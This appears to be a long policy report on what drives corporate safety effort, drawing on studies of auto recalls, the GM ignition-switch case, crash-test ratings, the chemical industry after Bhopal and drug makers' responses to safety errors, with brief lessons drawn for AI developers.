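In the working paper *Why Do Automakers Initiate Recalls?* (2019), Ahmet Colak and Robert Bray separated two motives for recalls. A maker may want to avoid a government order, or to stop its cars failing on the road, since failures bring complaints, repair bills and lost customers. Colak and Bray used a structural model, in which researchers write down what each side gains and loses from a decision, then find the values for those gains and losses that best reproduce the decisions actually made. Their model is also a game, meaning that the maker's best choice depends on what it expects the regulator to do.

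A simplified version shows how this method can tell the motives apart. Suppose a maker recalls a car when

f·n + g·p > R

Here n is the number of failures the recall would prevent, f is what each failure costs the maker, p is the chance that NHTSA will order a recall if the maker doesn't start one, g is the extra cost of being ordered to act, and R is the cost of the recall. Suppose a brake defect and a steering defect would each cost $150 million to recall. The brake defect would cause 100 failures and has a 10% chance of leading to an NHTSA order. The steering defect would cause 20 failures and has a 50% chance of leading to one.

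| What the maker cares about | Value of recalling for brakes | Value of recalling for steering | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly failures (f = $2 million, g = $100 million) | $210 million | $90 million | Brakes only |
| Mostly orders (f = $0.5 million, g = $400 million) | $90 million | $210 million | Steering only |

If many makers recall cars for defects like the one in the brakes but ignore defects like the one in the steering, a researcher can infer that failures matter more to them than the threat of regulatory action. But complaints about failures also make the regulator more likely to act, so the number of failures and the chance of regulatory action usually rise together. The researcher therefore has to estimate how much each matters from cases in which they diverge.

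Cho and colleagues report that Colak and Bray found makers start recalls to avoid consumer complaints rather than government orders. This counts against the view that companies act mainly because a regulator might force them to. It is weaker evidence that they act on their own estimates of risk. A maker can learn from a complaint that its car may be dangerous, but the complaint also brings outside pressure, since the customer may sue or buy from a competitor next time. NHTSA may also influence makers without ordering anything, because news of an investigation can generate complaints.

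Car makers' finances also affected when they issued recalls. Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that makers delayed recalls when they had debt about to fall due, and that the effect was large. NHTSA did not time its investigations around these debts, so the delays probably came from the makers. Airlines' profits similarly affected how they responded to accidents.

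Makers also watch each other. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study of recall dates and share prices, found that one company's recall tends to set off a cluster of others, and that the share-price penalty depends on a company's place in the cluster. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, reports that makers delay recalls to avoid being the first safety story in the news. A maker in the middle of a cluster may have found its defect months earlier through its own tests, so a competitor's recall may explain only when it announced the defect.

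*The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) studied 22 car makers from June 2009 to December 2020 and found that press coverage of a maker's safety affected its voluntary recalls only when the defects were severe. Cho and colleagues also cite research by Hora and others, who found that companies took longer over preventive recalls than over recalls that reacted to harm. This suggests that companies decide faster when they have evidence of an injury than when they only forecast one.

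### Whether makers learn from recalls

A recall deals with cars already on the road. Outside pressure could plausibly make a recall more or less likely to lead the maker to build safer cars afterwards. A company that chooses to act may study the problem more thoroughly than one acting under orders, which may become defensive and do the minimum. But an order may also shock a complacent company into investigating more deeply than it would have by itself.

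Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, tested these arguments on recalls by makers that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. They measured learning by whether a maker had fewer mandated recalls later. By this measure, makers learned more from voluntary recalls than from mandated ones, partly because they investigated mandated recalls less deeply.

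The two kinds of recall also tend to involve different cars and companies. *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) studied the six largest makers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to start larger recalls for less hazardous defects, and these more often involved older models and financially weak companies. Makers were more likely to start cheap recalls. A financially weak company has less money to improve its next models, whoever starts the recall. An older model may also be out of production, so the company has less to learn from its faults. Some of the difference that Haunschild and Rhee found could therefore come from the companies and cars involved.

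In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (2013), Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 makes, such as Lexus and Chevrolet, from 1995 to 2011. These makes accounted for about 95% of American passenger car sales. For each year, the researchers divided the number of cars a make recalled by its sales in the previous year. The average was 0.88, or almost one car recalled for every car sold the year before, though the figure varied enormously.

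They compared changes in this ratio with changes in three later outcomes. The first was reliability, measured by the number of problems owners reported in the first 90 days of ownership in a survey by the research firm J.D. Power. The survey covers all of a make's new models, including those it had not recalled, so an improvement suggests that the maker did more than repair the faulty cars. The other two outcomes were the number of later recalls and the number of injuries in accidents caused by vehicle faults.

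All three outcomes improved slightly after larger recalls. If the coefficients are in the same units as the study's summary figures, a make that recalled an additional year's worth of cars had about 0.7 fewer problems per 100 new cars the following year. A year after that, it had 0.9 fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of 70, and 0.07 fewer recalls, compared with an average of seven. The average make, which sold about 462,000 cars a year, would thus have to recall that many more cars to prevent about 0.4 injuries a year through this effect, in addition to any that the repairs themselves prevented.

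The improvement was greater when a maker's models shared more parts and factories, presumably because a lesson from one model applied to the others. It was smaller for brands that consumers already rated highly. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a brand with a good reputation can face less criticism after a recall, and so has less reason to change.

The study followed each make over time, so permanent differences between companies cannot explain the results. But recalls were not random, and a maker with serious quality problems may recall many cars and redesign its factories for the same reason. In that case, the recall did not cause the better reliability. The injury data come from a federal record of fatal crashes, which leaves out most accidents, and the J.D. Power survey counts minor annoyances along with dangerous faults.

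### General Motors' ignition switch

Statistics on completed recalls leave out the defects that makers do not act on. General Motors (GM) failed to act on one for about a decade. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily, so a knee or a heavy key ring could shift it out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The table draws on the lawyer Anton Valukas's 2014 inquiry for GM and on the company's 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors.

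| Date | What people at GM knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves a switch that turns more easily than GM's own specification allows |
| 2004 | Staff find that the Cobalt can lose power while moving |
| 2005 | GM rejects a redesign, partly because of cost, and tells dealers to advise some drivers to lighten their key rings |
| 2006 | The same engineer approves a stronger switch but leaves the part number unchanged |
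| 2007 | GM receives a police report linking the switch to airbags that did not inflate |
| Spring 2012 | Some staff know that the switch can disable the airbags |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's family discovers that GM changed the part |
| February 2014 | GM starts the recall |

GM knew about the fault in 2004 but did not recognise how dangerous it was. Staff treated a stalled engine as an inconvenience, since the driver could still steer and brake, and for years they did not connect it to the airbags. The changed part, which kept its old number, then confused other investigators because newer cars did not show the problem. Until 2012, GM's inaction was largely due to a poor internal estimate of the risk. After that, some employees understood the danger, but GM still took almost two more years to recall the cars, so the better estimate alone was not enough to make it act.

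NHTSA also missed the defect. It considered a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010 but saw no clear trend in the complaints. A lawsuit finally exposed the changed part, because the family's lawyers could demand documents and take cars apart. So besides threatening a penalty, lawsuits can force out evidence that neither the company nor the regulator has put together.

Fortune's *Auto recalls rising* (2015) describes how GM's apparently routine recall of 800,000 Cobalts grew to 2.6 million cars. Mary Barra, GM's new chief executive, testified before Congress on April 1 and 2, 2014. By June GM had added 35 safety investigators and dismissed 15 employees. The defect was eventually linked to 124 deaths, and GM paid $900 million to settle criminal charges.

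GM also began recalling cars for many other defects. *What's Driving the Recall Surge?* (Stephens, 2014) reports that by late July the company had issued 60 recalls covering more than 25 million vehicles in the United States. Fortune counted 84 recalls and 27 million vehicles for the whole year, so GM recalled most of those vehicles within five months of the first hearing.

Some of those cars were 1997 models. They had not become more dangerous in 2014, so the surge fits the pressure explanation far better than the risk explanation. GM's new investigators may well have raised its estimate of the risk from old faults, but GM hired them because of the scandal. GM may also have chosen to announce as much bad news as possible while its reputation was already damaged.

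The scandal seems to have affected other makers too, though the record total for 2014 exaggerates this. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) gives 63 million recalled vehicles for the year and attributes the record to airbags made by the supplier Takata, some of which exploded. But GM recalled 27 million vehicles, while Honda and nine other makers recalled about 18 million because of the airbags. Subtracting both from the total leaves about 18 million. Makers other than GM had recalled about 21 million in 2013, so the number of vehicles recalled for other defects did not generally rise.

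The number of separate recalls rose by 171, from 632 in 2013 to 803 in 2014. But GM accounted for less than half of that increase, even if all 84 of its 2014 recalls are counted as additional. Other makers apparently started more recalls, many of them small. Edmunds' *Why Are So Many Cars Being Recalled?* attributes the rise to makers policing themselves more strictly to avoid fines and bad publicity, and reports that safety specialists saw no sign that cars had become less safe.

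These totals depend on what researchers count. Fortune gives 74 million vehicles and 902 recalls for 2014, while NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) leaves recalls of tyres, child seats and equipment out of its yearly series. More recalls can mean more defects or more effort to find them. GM's recalls of older cars make the second explanation convincing for 2014, but the yearly total alone would not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

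### A crash test for one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, also puts pressure on car makers by publishing crash-test ratings. No law requires cars to pass its tests, but buyers can compare the ratings and makers use them in advertisements.

In 2012 the institute introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. This resembles a car clipping a tree or the corner of another vehicle. Much of the force misses the structures makers had designed to absorb a frontal crash, so the impact can push the front wheel and the pillar beside the door into the space around the driver's legs.

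Only three of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, earned one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable". All 11 had done well in the institute's older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. Makers had apparently designed for the older test and left the cars weak just outside the area it covers. They responded quickly to the new ratings. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating.

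The institute next checked whether the improvements also protected the front passenger. In a study published in 2016, it ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that all had a good driver-side rating.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
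| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The RAV4 and Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. Other models looked the same on both sides but performed differently, so a buyer could not have found the weakness by inspecting one.

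It was reasonable for makers to strengthen the driver's side first in the short term, as the institute itself had accepted. Every moving car has a driver, but many carry no front passenger, so the same money prevents more injuries on the driver's side. That doesn't justify leaving the passenger's side weak for years, and the Tucson showed that a maker could protect both sides in an ordinary small SUV. The makers' changes also closely matched what the test measured. If they had worked only from their own estimates of crash risk, they would have had little reason to wait until 2012 to strengthen the driver's side.

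In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side, and from 2018 a car needed a good or acceptable rating there to win its highest award. Of the first 13 midsize cars it rated on that side, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal. Those cars belong to a different class from the seven SUVs, so their better results do not directly measure improvement. The RAV4 is a closer comparison because Toyota redesigned it for 2019, and the new version earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Makers could have started work before the first ratings appeared, because the institute had said in 2016 that it was considering passenger-side ratings.

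The ratings improved protection, but mostly in the crashes the institute tested. An AI developer facing a published test could likewise train its model to handle the listed dangers but not similar ones. The best safeguard may be for evaluators to vary their tests, as the institute did when it turned the cars around.

### Failures that researchers can count

Car failures are common enough to measure. The average make in Kalaignanam and colleagues' study had seven recalls a year, and drivers sent NHTSA tens of thousands of complaints. When a maker neglects a defect or strengthens only one side of a car, the result can eventually appear in crash records. Researchers can then compare the maker's own estimate of risk with what happened on the road.

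There is no such record for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Suppose an AI developer's system has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and new safeguards halve that to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% without the safeguards and about 95% with them, so a decade without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the developer had adopted them.

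## Chemical makers: the Bhopal disaster and public emissions data

Car defects harm people a few at a time, whereas a single chemical accident has killed thousands. American chemical plants also report how much toxic material they release each year. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Hoffman (1999), in *Institutional Evolution and Change*, counted more than 3,000 dead and 300,000 injured, and some estimates of the deaths reach 20,000.

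### What followed Bhopal

In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, where companies share methods of preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The next year Congress passed a right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that factories release. Since 1987, factories with at least ten full-time employees have reported to it if they handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical. In 1988 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989.

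Bhopal and a later leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, showed plant owners what such an accident could do and brought them new critics, though American plants were no more dangerous after Bhopal than before it. We can therefore tell from the dates that Bhopal set off the effort, but not whether owners feared the harm or the punishment more. Insurers also reacted. Hoffman cites a 1988 government report that found the average premium for pollution cover had risen to as much as 11 times its 1982 level.

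### Rules that make plants study their own dangers

Federal safety rules came later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard for hazardous chemical processes in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added its Risk Management Program under the Clean Air Act in 1996. The law firm DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) explains that the programme covers both preventing releases and limiting the damage from them. A plant that holds more than a set amount of certain chemicals must work out how far a worst-case release could spread. At the more hazardous plants, a team must also study what could go wrong at each step of the process, such as a valve sticking or a cooling system losing power, and update the study at least every five years.

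These rules use outside pressure to make owners estimate their own risk. An owner who installs a second valve after such a study is acting on the plant's own findings, but might never have looked for the problem without the law. As in the model from the first section, if the study reveals more danger than the owner expected, safety effort should rise even though the penalty for harm has not changed. The study also leaves a written record of what the owner knew, which inspectors and victims' lawyers can use later.

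The EPA's requirements beyond this have changed with each recent administration. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, recounts that the agency expanded the programme in 2017, though many of the new provisions never took effect. The EPA cut back many of them in 2019, then restored and extended them in 2024. On February 24, 2026, it proposed weakening the programme again in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal covers 14 subjects, including the 2024 requirement that some plants analyse whether they could switch to safer technology.

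The public comment period had closed by August 7, when the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later in the year. The 2024 rule stays in force until a final rule replaces it, but most of its new duties do not apply until 2027. The proposal would bring the EPA's requirements closer to OSHA's standard, which also requires hazard analysis, so that basic duty would remain.

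### What Responsible Care asked of companies

Chemical companies had a shared reason to improve their image. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless firm could damage the reputation of a careful one. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major industry crisis than before it. This harm decreased once the industry set up a self-regulation programme.

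Responsible Care contains ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specify procedures but not results. The code on pollution calls for continuing reductions of no specified size, and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the reports. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

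### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined the same question with different methods. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that the programme did much better on accidents than on emissions.

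| Study | Years | Plants | What it measured | Estimated effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Emissions, weighted by toxicity | Slower improvement, or no clear effect |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Emissions, weighted by toxicity | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |

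King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were from the prediction. Suppose a typical plant cuts its weighted emissions from 100 to 80 in a year, while a member's plant of the same size and type goes from 130 to 120. The member's plant has become cleaner, but its emissions are now 40 above the typical plant's instead of 30.

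Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and to pollute more than others in the same branch. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Annual improvement sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

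The evidence that members did worse is fairly weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on firms that joined or left during the study, but few did, with membership growing only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The study gives more reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution than to think it increased it.

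Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to learn from other members or to protect its image, so its poor results would be little evidence against the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but do not directly influence how much a plant pollutes.

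An earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care adds less to the company's costs, because it already has to do some of the required work. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes more likely to belong to the programme, although nothing has directly changed there. The researchers could reduce the effect of self-selection by using differences in membership that arise this way. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

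Pollution at all the plants in the study fell by an average of 4% a year, so an increase of 15.9% offsets between three and four years of that decline. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Relative to plant size, the published version found an increase of 15.1%, while the draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average change in some tests and an increase of 7–9% in others. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

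### Accidents at members' plants

The accident study counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. A presentation of the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives the unadjusted rates. Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, and other firms had 1.12.

The researchers adjusted for plant size, pollution, past inspections and other differences. Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so to help account for this, the researchers used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act already required firms to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could join at little extra cost. Equipment that removes them from exhaust air should have little direct effect on whether a vessel explodes or a worker falls.

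By this method, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a reduction of 2.99, or 69%. The estimated reduction was larger, at 5.75, for accidents that involved the chemical process or violations of rules related to the programme's codes.

These estimates cannot all be right, because they imply that without the programme, members would have had more accidents of the narrower kind (6.70 per 100 plants) than accidents of every kind (4.31). In the presentation, both results are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a programme with no effect would produce results this strong up to one time in ten. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

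The smaller estimate, 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, is more plausible. It comes from matching members' plants with other plants that seemed about equally likely to belong to the programme. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this estimate implies that the programme prevented about three in ten of the accidents they would otherwise have had. But matching can account only for differences that the researchers recorded, so unrecorded differences between the plants could still affect the result.

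The programme may have worked better on accidents than on toxic releases because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. An accident can injure a firm's own workers, wreck its equipment and raise its insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that closer attention from senior managers can prevent many accidents, and that Responsible Care encouraged this through safety audits and meetings where chief executives pressed one another. Cutting toxic releases usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and it does less for profits, especially as several of the chemicals were unregulated.

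In the model from the first section, D is the loss a company suffers even if no outsider punishes it. D is high for a serious accident and low for routine pollution, because most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Mild pressure from other companies could be enough to improve safety when each company already wanted to avoid accidents, but too weak to make companies pay for pollution cuts that mostly benefited their neighbours.

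Some of the difference may come from the measurements. Companies estimate and report their own emissions, so a company that keeps careful records may appear to pollute more than one that doesn't. A death or several hospital admissions is much harder to leave out.

### What outside certification added

Nash observed in *Industry Codes of Practice* that trade associations had generally done little to check whether members followed their codes. But in 2005 the chemical association began requiring its members to obtain certification from independent auditors, and all of them had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

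Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of 1,136 plants could miss a modest improvement. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) also found no discernible effect on emissions, which plants report every year.

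An earlier draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), contains two likely reasons. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not require a particular level of emissions. Also, the share of the programme's original activities covered by law rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, which left less for certification to improve.

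King and Lenox thought outside checks needed to be backed by penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose safety association had twice given the government regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### Publishing emissions figures

The Toxics Release Inventory set no limits on emissions, so any effect it had must have come from the information. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, looked at companies whose share prices fell most on the day their emissions became public. These companies later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did.

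Investor pressure is the obvious explanation, but the figures may also have surprised managers who had never seen their company's releases added up. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. King and Lenox found that heavy polluters generally improved faster than others, and suggested that these polluters still had cheap reductions to make or had suffered an accidental release that did not recur the next year.

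*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effectiveness. If the published figures did lead refineries to reduce emissions, it was most probably because state and local governments used them. The study also argued that earlier work had underestimated the benefits of conventional limits on non-toxic pollutants.

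*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compared the threat of regulation across states, treating high membership in conservation groups as a sign that a state was more likely to regulate. Toxic releases fell more in states with higher membership. The paper's theory is that companies clean up just enough to make a campaign for stricter laws not worth mounting. But conservation groups can also criticise companies directly, so the result may reflect other local pressure as well as the threat of a new law.

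### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tests the effect of publicity more rigorously, mostly at factories and building sites of all kinds. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. It did not announce the rule. In a region with the lower cutoff, an employer fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000 but was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, and compared those near employers fined just above the cutoff with those near employers fined just below it.

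The offices did not always issue the press releases the rule called for, so the calculation has to allow for the missing ones. In Johnson's 2017 draft, a penalty just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. It also reduced the violations found in later inspections nearby by an average of 0.45. If the press releases caused the whole reduction, each one prevented 0.45/0.26, or about 1.7 violations per inspection. That is 73% of the 2.36 violations that inspectors otherwise found on average.

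The improvement lasted for all three years that Johnson studied. Inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital also became less common nearby. In the published paper, Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft's estimate was 40 or more, but it left out any effect on workplaces that OSHA did not inspect.

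Pressure explains this result much better than new knowledge of risk does. A press release about one factory contained no test results for neighbouring factories. Their managers could still have learned of a hazard from it, but then they would probably have corrected mainly the problems it described. Johnson found that other kinds of violation fell at least as much as those did.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that bad publicity led to workplace improvements in areas with strong unions but not where unions were weak. The most likely reason is that the publicity gave workers a stronger case for demanding safer conditions, and unions gave them the power to insist.

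### Did the industry act on what it already knew?

Hoffman's history covers a much longer period. It draws on 2,358 articles about the environment in the trade magazine *Chemical Week* from 1960 to 1993 and more than 3,500 records of federal environmental lawsuits. Hoffman divided these years into four stages.

| Stage | Public events around its start | Main themes in the magazine |
|---|---|---|
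| 1962–1970 | Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* | Technical solutions |
| 1971–1982 | First Earth Day; creation of the EPA | Regulation and enforcement |
| 1983–1988 | Removal of the EPA's head, Anne Gorsuch | Preventing pollution and cooperating with regulators |
| 1989–1993 | Bhopal, the ozone hole, public emissions data and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | Management and Responsible Care |

The history of the pesticide DDT is the best evidence that knowledge of a danger alone did little to draw chemical makers' attention. Scientists had documented DDT's possible dangers since the Second World War, yet *Chemical Week* published fewer than five articles on the environment in 1960. Its coverage grew more than fivefold between 1962 and 1970, after *Silent Spring* had brought the dangers to a wide audience.

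The response to a disaster also depended on what legislators were already debating. In 1976 an accident at Seveso, Italy, released a toxic cloud over a populated area, as one at Bhopal did eight years later. Hoffman argues that Seveso led to a ban on dioxin because American policy then focused on banning dangerous substances. Bhopal led to public reporting because the debate had moved to what companies should disclose.

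The magazine's environmental coverage declined during the 1970s, once the EPA was setting standards. After Bhopal, the magazine ran a weekly section on the disaster, but its environmental coverage as a whole grew slowly until 1988. Coverage then rose very quickly, around the time that companies' emissions became public and Responsible Care began. In 1992, chemical companies devoted nearly 10% of their capital spending to complying with environmental rules, compared with an average of under 2% across industry.

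Hoffman acknowledged that the study could only infer what caused these changes. The study probably overstates the importance of public events somewhat, because Hoffman used histories of the environmental movement to decide where to look for turning points. Using a trade magazine has a similar effect, because magazines report news, and their coverage would follow public events even if companies had been quietly acting on their own tests for years. The study is therefore better evidence of what the industry discussed than of why individual companies spent money on safety.

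### A lesson and a limit for AI

The rules that make chemical plants study their own hazards offer the most useful lesson for AI. A similar law can require developers to investigate dangers they might prefer not to examine, and let a regulator act on the findings. Such a law matters most for harms that fall mainly on outsiders, because Responsible Care did little about those while companies judged their own progress.

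The comparison with AI is limited because nobody publishes a measure of AI harm comparable to pounds of arsenic released. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against its emissions because the law made members and non-members report the same data. The scores for AI developers' voluntary commitments mostly record what the companies disclose about their own practices. A developer could therefore score well while its systems became more dangerous, and no annual figure would show outsiders the change.

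## Drug makers: safety work after a serious error, and its decline

Most studies of car and chemical makers measure the results of safety effort, such as recalls, accidents and pollution. Drug makers' effort is easier to measure directly, because clinical trials, scientific papers and patent applications leave dated records. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used such records to study how drug companies responded to a serious safety error and whether the response lasted.

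### More trials and fewer patents

The study's theory came from NASA's experience with the space shuttle. After Challenger exploded in 1986, the agency hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and tightened its procedures. Avoiding launch delays then gradually became more important again, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry.

To see whether companies go through the same cycle, the researchers studied all 146 firms that introduced a drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004 with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval. Of these, 48 had a serious drug error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Such an error could lead a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. It could also lead the FDA to refuse approval for a new drug or require a boxed warning, the most prominent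 warning on a label. The category therefore includes both drugs that had already hurt patients and drugs that the FDA blocked before they could.

The researchers measured a company's attention to safety by its clinical trials and the articles it published about them, and its attention to innovation by its patent applications. After a serious error, companies ran more and larger trials and published more of the results, while their patent applications fell significantly. Both changes then faded. Polidoro added in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016) that the extra safety work covered the company's other drugs too.

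Polidoro described the change as a shift in the burden of proof. Just after an error, a company will not launch a product until someone has shown that it is safe, but years later it will launch unless someone has shown that the product is unsafe. If early tests left a 20% chance that a drug had a serious fault, the company would hold the drug back soon after an error but sell it years later.

The researchers offered several reasons why this safety work fades. The public and the press move on to other events, and a few years without an error make managers feel safer than they are. Staff who remember the error leave, new executives arrive with other priorities, and investors want new products. By contrast, AI developers that weakened their pledges to pause mostly blamed competitors.

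### What the drug study cannot show

Like an incident at an AI developer, a serious drug error brings both blame and new information, so the rise in trials could reflect either outside pressure or the company's own estimate of risk. Some of the new trials may also have had little to do with managers' attitudes. When the FDA rejects a drug, the company often has to run another trial if it still wants to sell it. This would raise the number of trials even at a company that had learned nothing, but it would not explain the additional work on other drugs. That work is the best evidence that the change went beyond fixing the problems with one drug.

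The drop in patent applications could have a similarly simple cause, since a company that loses an important drug has less money for research. Patenting might also have fallen without the error. A company that has just launched many drugs has more chances of a serious error, and its patenting may have been unusually high beforehand.

It is also unclear whether the decline was a mistake. Companies run trials to answer questions, and they can reasonably run fewer once they have the answers. The study covers only eight years, so there was little time to observe what followed an error in 2003 or 2004. To show that companies forgot something important, a researcher would need to know whether their later drugs were more dangerous as a result.

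### How fast the lessons of failure fade

A study of more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, measured how quickly organisations forget what they learn. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success, strategy+business reported. If those rates stayed constant, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in less than eight months.

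"Knowledge" here is a statistical estimate based on how much past launches improved later ones, and such estimates can be wrong. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested a standard method on simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and the method still found strong evidence of learning. This kind of error can arise because, for example, a company with exactly one failure has a perfect record afterward, however little it learned. This is less of a problem for the drug study's main result, because the researchers counted trials and papers rather than later failures.

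Liu and Triantis simulated the cycle on a computer in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their simulation, attention to safety jumps after an error, then erodes in proportion to how much is left. If the erosion time is two years, 61% of the attention remains after one year and 37% after two. Knowledge slowly follows attention as it rises and falls, and the chance of another error increases as knowledge declines.

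The simulation contains no new data, so it cannot confirm that real companies behave this way. It does show an awkward consequence of the theory, which is that a careful company makes fewer errors and therefore learns less from them.

### Drug factories between inspections

Safety work can also decline without a preceding scandal. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used repeated FDA inspections of drug factories around the world to measure how well staff followed quality routines, such as cleaning equipment and recording each step. Factories commonly followed the routines less well as time passed after an inspection, and the next inspection halted the decline. The law required these routines throughout, and managers knew that inspectors would return.

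The researchers related the decline to the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so each doubling of that time has the same effect. In their model, quality falls as much between one and two years after an inspection as between two and four. An *Erratum* later corrected the sign of one figure in their results table.

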